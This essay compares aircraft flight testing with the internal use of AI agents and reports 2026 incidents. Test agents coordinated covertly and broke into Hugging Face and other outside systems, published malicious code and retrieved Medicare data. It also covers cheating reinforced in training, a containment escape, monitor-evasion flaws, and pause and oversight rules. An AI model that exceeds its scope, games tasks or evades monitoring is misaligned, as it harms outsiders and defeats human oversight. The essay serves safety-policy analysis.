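The lake bed at Muroc gave pilots somewhere flat to land, and the empty desert around it meant that wreckage seldom fell on anyone. Physics also limits how far wreckage can go. If an aircraft breaks up in level flight at speed v and height h, a heavy piece of it will land, ignoring air resistance, within a distance of

d = v × √(2h / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On the X-59's first supersonic flight, at Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet, a piece would have fallen for about 52 seconds and d would have been about 10.5 miles. Air resistance shortens the distance for heavy pieces, although wind can carry light panels further. A team can draw this area on a map before take-off and keep it clear of towns. An intact aircraft can go much further, as Armstrong's X-15 did when it overshot the base towards Los Angeles.

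Teams also limit the number of people on board. The X-59 carries only its pilot, and another pilot in a chase aircraft can spot smoke or a loose panel that the X-59 pilot cannot see. Larger aircraft need more crew, which is partly why five people died in the YB-49 and four in the G650. Ejection seats and parachutes are meant to protect those on board, but they did not save Kincheloe or Apt.

The X-56A carries nobody, and a pilot flies it from the ground. Lockheed Martin built two of these small jets for research by the US Air Force and NASA. Each is a flying wing 28 feet across and cheap enough for the programme to risk losing. Engineers can swap its stiff wings for thin, flexible ones that would flutter within its normal range of speeds. They can then fly it past the flutter speed on purpose to test whether the control system can suppress the vibration. In 2015 one of the two crashed soon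 after take-off and hurt nobody.

The worst exception to this care came on 6 September 1952, at the Farnborough air show in England. John Derry, who had dived the DH.108 past Mach 1 four years earlier, was displaying the prototype of another de Havilland jet, the DH.110. It broke up in a fast turn in front of the crowd, and an engine fell among people watching from a hillside. By the usual count, 29 spectators died, along with Derry and his observer, Anthony Richards. The total of 31 was one more than the British ministry had counted among its own staff in four and a half years of testing.

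Investigators concluded that the wing failed under the combined load of pulling and rolling. The same failure over an empty range would probably have killed only the two people on board. Derry was flying a display rather than a test, but his aircraft was a prototype whose structure was not yet fully understood, and the organisers had put thousands of people underneath it. Later displays kept aircraft further from the crowd.

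### Four incidents in the summer of 2026

There is no formula for how far harm from an AI agent can spread, as there is for wreckage. With an internet connection, an agent can reach a server in another country as easily as one in the next room, and outsiders' protection depends largely on whatever security they happen to have.

In early July, OpenAI was running hacking tests on several models, including a research model that it did not intend to release. It had reduced the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of the tens of thousands launched found a way to exchange messages. On 11 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for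 METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI nevertheless called the figure for the attack accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

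According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and three days later a security alert led OpenAI to start tracing its own agents.

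California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November. *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*, from the Dutch computer users' association HCC, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges Hugging Face's entire security team had to spend two weeks responding to the attack. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, according to Inc. Russia.

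OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that six runs, the earliest in April, had broken into three organisations. Four hit the same company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model took and used. In the sixth, an unreleased model got into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by publication had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

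In the incident at the UK institute, AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and stopped every run within about an hour of discovering the problem.

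The Australian case took longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September the company emailed an address for public tip-offs. Staff there opened the message a day and a half later. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

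| Incident | Setting | Time until the tester noticed | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | 8 days | Private data and credentials taken |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Evaluation | Up to about three months | Live data and credentials taken |
| UK institute | Evaluation | 3 days | Attempts to deceive real people, no lasting harm found |
| Medicare portal | Evaluation or training | Up to 54 days | Non-public statistics retrieved |

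A flight-test team knows about a crash immediately. Three of these four incidents took more than a week to come to light, and the Medicare portal's owners learned of theirs 84 days after it happened.

### Evaluation, training and ordinary work

None of the four incidents happened while an agent was doing its developer's ordinary work. Only that kind of work widens agents' autonomy the way a flight-test team widens an envelope, so the incidents are indirect evidence about it.

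At Hugging Face, in Anthropic's tests and at AISI, people had told the agents to break into computers, without the safeguards that normally stop them from doing so. Many of OpenAI's tasks may also have been impossible. None of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. These conditions are very different from a request to fix an invoice page. The rates in these tests don't apply to such a request either, since they vary enormously even between hacking tests, from six runs in 141,006 at Anthropic to ten in 122 at AISI.

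The Hugging Face case is the most informative of the three about internal use because the agents gained control of machines that OpenAI's researchers rely on. Anthropic ran its tests on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox. Those two cases are evidence of what agents can do to outsiders, but not of what the same agents would do with a developer's own code.

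OpenAI's trouble began in training, when developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks so that it succeeds more often. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, two months before the attack, and by 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. Aviation has no close equivalent, because a model in a wind tunnel cannot leave the tunnel. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. This finding matters for internal use because a model keeps what it learns in training. The research model would have kept the habit of cheating if OpenAI had given it to staff for everyday research.

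The Medicare breach is harder to classify because accounts differ on the stage at which it happened. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI says the Australian breaches happened during evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes the opening statement of OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who describes the stage as "internal training and evaluation". At either stage, nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was researching medical spending, a task that an employee or customer might assign, so this breach is the closest of the four to ordinary work.

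The breach is poor evidence of how often such breaches happen, because OpenAI found it in a review of billions of runs. At one breach in ten million runs, a billion runs would still produce a hundred, so a rate too low for any test to detect can still harm many people.

There is little public evidence that agents have harmed outsiders during ordinary internal work. The clearest case is the long-horizon model's unauthorised contest entry, which did little damage. Anthropic's monitors blocked the worst actions it has described by its own staff's agents. This is encouraging, but the developers looked hardest where they expected trouble. OpenAI's review covered evaluation and training, and Anthropic's began with hacking tests. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of further incidents across the major companies by the end of July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more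 than 80 cases of losing control of experimental agents, only 27 of them public.

### Why internal use may be the dangerous place

Staging relies on the assumption that the early stages are the safe ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 Apollo Research report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, disputes this for AI. It argues that the most capable systems will be used first inside the companies that make them, where hardly any rules apply. If a company does AI research with a system that has unintended aims, the system could pass those aims on or weaken the means of detecting them. The report also warns that a company could gain great power this way before anyone outside knew.

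Who is harmed depends on what the agent is working on. An agent that fixes the invoice page can at worst break invoices. An agent that works on training can introduce faults into the next model, whereas a pilot who crashed the X-1 could not have altered the drawings for the X-15. The agent may write the program that grades a new model's answers, choose the examples the model learns from, or edit the monitor that will watch it. A mistake in any of these does no visible damage on the day. It appears months later in a model that millions of people use, and by then the faulty code may be hard to find.

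Whether such faults would pile up depends on how many of them people catch. Suppose that staff catch a share c of a model's harmful faults before they can affect the next model, and that each fault they miss leads on average to b faults in that model. Each fault then leaves

r = b × (1 − c)

faults in the next version. If r is below 1, inherited faults die out. If it is above 1, they multiply. With b = 2, staff who catch 60% have r = 0.8, and after five versions about a third of the original number remain. Staff who catch 40% have r = 1.2 and two and a half times as many. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b or c for any developer. The model also leaves out the possibility that Apollo fears most, an agent that hides its faults from the people looking for them, so that c falls as agents improve.

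There is no public evidence that an agent has deliberately tampered with its successor. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July to be low, and the sabotage tests by Souly, Kirk and colleagues confirmed no cases. Bonta alleges, however, that OpenAI's agents got into the systems the company uses to roll out models and manage secret credentials. If that is right, the agents reached some of the systems Apollo was worried about, though they seem to have been pursuing test scores.

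AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It wrote that harm may now come from capable agents acting beyond their scope in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public models.

### Whether staff would notice

Somebody has to use a new model first, and staff are the best people to do it. They know what a normal session looks like, and they can read an agent's reasoning, stop it, and restore what it has broken from a backup. The systems it could damage mostly belong to the company that chose to take the risk, and employees are less likely than strangers to set an agent on a criminal errand. If a developer skipped this stage, its customers would run into the same faults and be less able to recognize them. Aircraft manufacturers have their own pilots make first flights for the same reason, and it is a good one. The best example of this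 approach working is OpenAI's withdrawal of its long-horizon model.

OpenAI is also the best counterexample. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. When the internal service failed in July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. The security team removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began about six weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

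So the staff did notice, but the people who understood what they had seen were not the ones deciding whether to continue. Similarly, at Gulfstream, nobody connected the two rolls with the stall prediction. Being close to the work is an advantage only if what people notice reaches those making the decisions.

OpenAI's employees have also had trouble getting warnings about information security heard. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff had complained to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The complaints are weak evidence about agents because they concerned spies and leaks, but the pressure to move fast is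 the same.

I think there is still a case for staff going first, but it is narrower than its defenders usually claim. It holds for faults that show up while somebody is watching and that a backup can undo. It is much weaker for a flaw in training code that looks like ordinary code, and even a skilled employee cannot restore another company's stolen data. Apollo's report fits this view. It proposes that companies decide, before internal use begins, which systems may have which access and who oversees them, but it does not ask companies to give up the internal stage.

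### Who agreed to the risk

A test pilot's consent depends on his knowing roughly what could happen, being able to refuse the flight, and being the one in the aircraft. Any of these can be partly missing. The G650's crew agreed to fly close to a stall, mistakenly believing that the stall warning would come in time. Apt knew about the danger at Mach 3 but had to judge it for the first time in a falling aircraft. The squadron pilots who received the F-100 had volunteered to fly fighters, but hardly any of them can have known that an Edwards pilot had advised against producing it.

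Employees of an AI company have agreed to much milder risks. They know that agents make mistakes, they chose the job, and they can leave it. A lost database or a ruined week is the kind of thing people accept at work. They have less say over the risks their colleagues take, since an engineer who is careful with her own agent still shares a cluster with thousands of others. They also cannot accept, on the public's behalf, the risk that a faulty successor poses.

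Nobody asked the outsiders for consent. Companies that hire people to attack their systems normally give consent in a written agreement that states what the attackers may touch. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had given OpenAI's agents such permission. Anthropic had an agreement with Irregular, the firm that built its test environments, but that agreement could not bind a security company that neither of them had in mind.

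Some of these outsiders ended up doing the testers' safety work. In the UK incident, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Chase pilots do a comparable job in flight tests, but they are briefed beforehand, have radios and are paid.

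The best defence of the testers is that outsiders benefit too. The public learns from hacking tests what a model can do before criminals get hold of it, and Astra's behaviour came to light before its release because AISI had run such tests. People accept other risks without being asked individually, such as aircraft flying over their houses, because a public authority has set the terms. This defence is stronger for evaluation than for internal work, which primarily helps the company build its next model sooner. It also depends on someone having set the terms. In an August survey, before the Medicare breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, The Straits Times reports, so developers cannot take their agreement for granted.

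Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. If that had been the rule in August, Services Australia would have found out roughly four weeks earlier, but the test had already reached its server in June.

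## Who can stop an AI developer from taking the next step

OpenAI's promise to notify people affected by a breach takes effect only after a breach. Flight testers also depend on people who can refuse a flight beforehand, some of whom do not work for the manufacturer.

### Who can refuse

A test pilot can turn down a flight or break one off, and the manufacturer's safety review board can reject the plan. The customer's own test pilots can advise against buying the aircraft, as Everest did with the F-100. The certifying agency can withhold approval, and in the United States a civil prototype may not fly until the FAA has issued an experimental certificate, which limits where and how the crew may fly it.

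| Flight testing | Nearest equivalent for agents used inside a developer | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Employee who runs the agent | Can stop that agent, but not a colleague's |
| Safety review board | The company's safety, security and research teams | Can stop a run if the company's leaders back them |
| Customer's test pilots | Outside evaluators such as METR | Can examine and report |
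| Certifying agency | None for routine internal use | None |

The third row leaves out a large difference between aircraft makers and AI developers. The US Air Force could have refused to buy the F-100, and North American Aviation needed the order. An AI developer that uses its own model for its own work is both manufacturer and customer, so no outsider can withhold an order.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the closest equivalent inside the companies to a control room's authority. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The Navy's rule for test pilots also treats doubt as a reason to stop. But everyone who receives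 the page works for OpenAI. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, which a less careful rival can avoid.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026. The table covers the main cases. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, it learns from rewards in practice environments. The terms of the spring and summer halts come from OpenAI's August post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

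| When | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: all changes to its RL environments | Faulty environments arriving faster than staff could vet them | About a month | Fix and re-certify each environment |
| Late July | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use the internet | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by job | Stronger isolation, job by job |
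| From 30 July | Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Three break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Verified sandboxes and live monitoring |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | The same break-ins | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automated check, with manual review for some |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work below its strictest security standard | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Varied by job | Move the job to a more secure environment |
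| August | OpenAI: RL training of models meant for release | Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: RL training and internal running of frontier models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Attack its own defences and repair the flaws |
| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Meet OpenAI's safety criteria |
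| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

The April freeze came before any of the summer's publicised incidents. Anthropic had rolled back three days of training in February after a model began addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer. By spring, the company was making practice environments faster than its staff could check them, and it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training.

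Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's September training pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, links it to agents that had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) ties it to an escape from a training environment on 20 September. The dates favour the second account, since the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart on 1 October, 11 days after 20 September.

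OpenAI used that pause well. Besides repairing the configuration error that the model had exploited, it set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. Those flaws would have remained open if OpenAI had fixed only the first error and restarted.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

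None of the halts stopped a company altogether. OpenAI kept training smaller models in August, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November while its next pretraining run was on hold. Withholding a release also does little to limit internal use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a debate among staff at both companies over whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. A model kept inside could still write training code, which is the situation Apollo Research warned about. The halts that bear most directly on agents' autonomy at work are therefore OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's decision, announced in November, to postpone the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

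### Rules fixed in advance, and decisions made afterwards

OpenAI's restriction on Astra is the clearest case of a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

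On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and it tightened its controls without waiting for certainty. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold but that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI itself had written the rule, measured the model and judged the safeguards.

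A rule in words also leaves room for dispute about whether anyone has crossed it, whereas a pilot with a limit of Mach 0.9 can check an instrument. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause. Those models had found and used a previously unknown flaw, but people can disagree about whether one such attack shows an ability to exploit "many" hardened systems.

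OpenAI and Anthropic decided on most of the other halts after something had gone wrong. OpenAI disputes this for its two-week pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company called the new measures part of a broader tightening, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Altman cited "various degrees of misalignment" in its best models. Those reasons may well be sincere, but no rule published before the attack had specified a two-week pause or a pause in RL training. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an exception, since the company insists that no incident prompted it, but it was also a matter of judgement.

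Setting a rule in advance matters because the decision is easier before anyone has something to lose. Holtoner decided against a speed limit for Apt and later regretted it. Still, a company that relies on judgement can respond to a danger its rules didn't cover, as Anthropic did in April.

One possible way to fix the rule problem is to set a numerical limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that one measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. This is scored by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

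On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a score between 0.68 and 0.70, which on the same assumption is a typical probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they would be.

This would be a continuous scale that a developer could read before using a model, like the speeds in a flight-test plan, but it has no known point of failure. Two companies with different test data could not compare scores, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to use several measures together, and he does not propose 0.68 to 0.70 as the ceiling.

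### A fourteen-day wait

Anthropic introduced a more concrete rule on 30 November. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

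A little arithmetic shows why the comparison fits. Suppose that developing the next model would take G days with the old model's help, and that the new model makes the work s times faster. With a wait of w days, the total time is

T = w + (G − w) / s

as long as w is shorter than G. The times below, in days, assume that G is 180.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
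|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 | 125 | 150 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 99 |

The 14-day rule barely slows a company while each model helps only moderately with research. If models begin to speed up research enormously, the rule would prevent a company from producing a new generation in less than 14 days. It would therefore constrain companies more as the danger Amodei is worried about approaches.

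The formula holds only if no capability research is done under the safety exemption, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Two weeks is also very short for an outside check. METR's published review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared 113 days later, longer than even a 90-day wait. An evaluator would have to work much faster, or an agency would have to use its power to extend the period, for the result to affect the decision.

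### Promises, evaluators and safety cases

Anthropic used to have a broader stopping rule, under which it would pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on.

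That is a serious argument, because a cautious company that falls behind loses influence over the most capable systems. But the rule then stops binding a company when competition is close, which is when the company is most tempted to hurry. Anthropic has since shown that it can stop without the pledge, but its halts were narrower than the old pledge would have required, and Anthropic itself decided how much to stop each time.

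In September, Anthropic promised to give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei's reason, quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), is that however long Anthropic's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with these evaluators.

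Evaluators inspect and report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes Amodei's outline of a federal law, in which evaluators check on site whether a company follows its safety rules and a regulator has the power to bar a model's release. An evaluator without a veto can still question an explanation before the next test, which nobody did at Gulfstream. But an evaluator's influence depends on the company listening or on the evaluator being free to publish, and Anthropic's redactions have already limited what METR could show.

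OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to begin or continue. In August, it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By November, it required an approved safety justification for any research job in which a model acts as an agent and could halt such jobs centrally, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on what they must demonstrate before going past the ceiling.

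A safety case moves the burden of proof to the people who want to take the next step. Employees had a warning in May, when they saw agents using an improvised message board, but the hacking tests went on by default. If the team running the tests had first needed to show that the agents were isolated, what the employees saw would have contradicted its case. The weak point is again who approves the case, which at OpenAI is the company itself.

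The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, goes little further. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. The accord may spread good practices, but signatories can leave without legal penalty, so it cannot stop a company that has decided to take the next step.

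### Whether the law reaches internal use

The European Union's AI Act mostly does not cover a developer's internal use of its own models. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. One of the act's explanatory recitals also exempts a developer's own model when staff use it for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. An agent that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might not qualify for that exemption. The voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it concerns models intended for the European market. A model that stays permanently inside a Californian company could fall outside both the act and the code. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw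 a model from the market, but that power applies to released models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office. Roughly, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Officials can seek fines from a company that breaks the law, but a company does not need the state's permission to give its staff a new model.

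New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it too relies more on publishing and reporting than on prior approval.

The strongest outside stop of 2026 came from export controls. On 12 June, the US government used them to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order explicitly included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), so it also restricted internal use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the order about three weeks later.

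A government can therefore stop some internal use almost overnight. But this order restricted use by nationality, so the agents could have done the same work for American staff. Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern. Without those details, a developer cannot fix the problem, just as an engineer cannot repair an aircraft without knowing why it was grounded. The order also set no test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted.

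Amodei's proposed law would come closer to what aviation regulators do. Companies would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. A mandatory waiting period would directly limit internal use, and an agency could lengthen it. The United States has no such law yet.

### Whether to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up, but he calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are large. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead over its nearest rival, but if every American developer had to wait,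 their order would not change. That explains the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends to Congress.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long learning to control much more capable systems will take. A domestic speed limit might be enough if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

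Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The year's events give him some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work without any law requiring it. But they did so mostly after their agents had reached other people's systems, and each company could judge only its own models. A company that waits also can't be sure that its rivals will. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, while Anthropic was holding back pretraining.

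President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Days earlier, he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His position leaves companies free to pause on their own but makes a compulsory speed limit unlikely while he is in office. However, his administration's June order shows it will stop a company when it sees a threat to national security.

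Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has written pages about controlling AI and none about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. A regulator that can extend a wait could indeed abuse that power or make mistakes. Aviation has accepted that risk for decades, partly because deaths from badly tested aircraft are worse than the money lost to delays. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from newcomers. That risk is real, and limiting the rules to the most capable models would reduce it but not remove it.

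Some observers also doubt that the calls to slow down are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its pretraining run or will see the run begin. In its stock-market filing of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that the run had been delayed by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but its exact length and effect are harder to check.

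Anthropic has argued that a general pause would need every leading laboratory to take part and a credible way of showing that they had slowed. A pause in training is harder to observe than a pause in test flights, which anyone watching the runway can confirm, because a training run happens inside a data centre and looks much like any other computing. Embedded evaluators could help even without a veto. With an employee's access, they could see whether a run had started or whether staff were using a new model before its waiting period ended, and could tell the company's rivals that it had kept its word.
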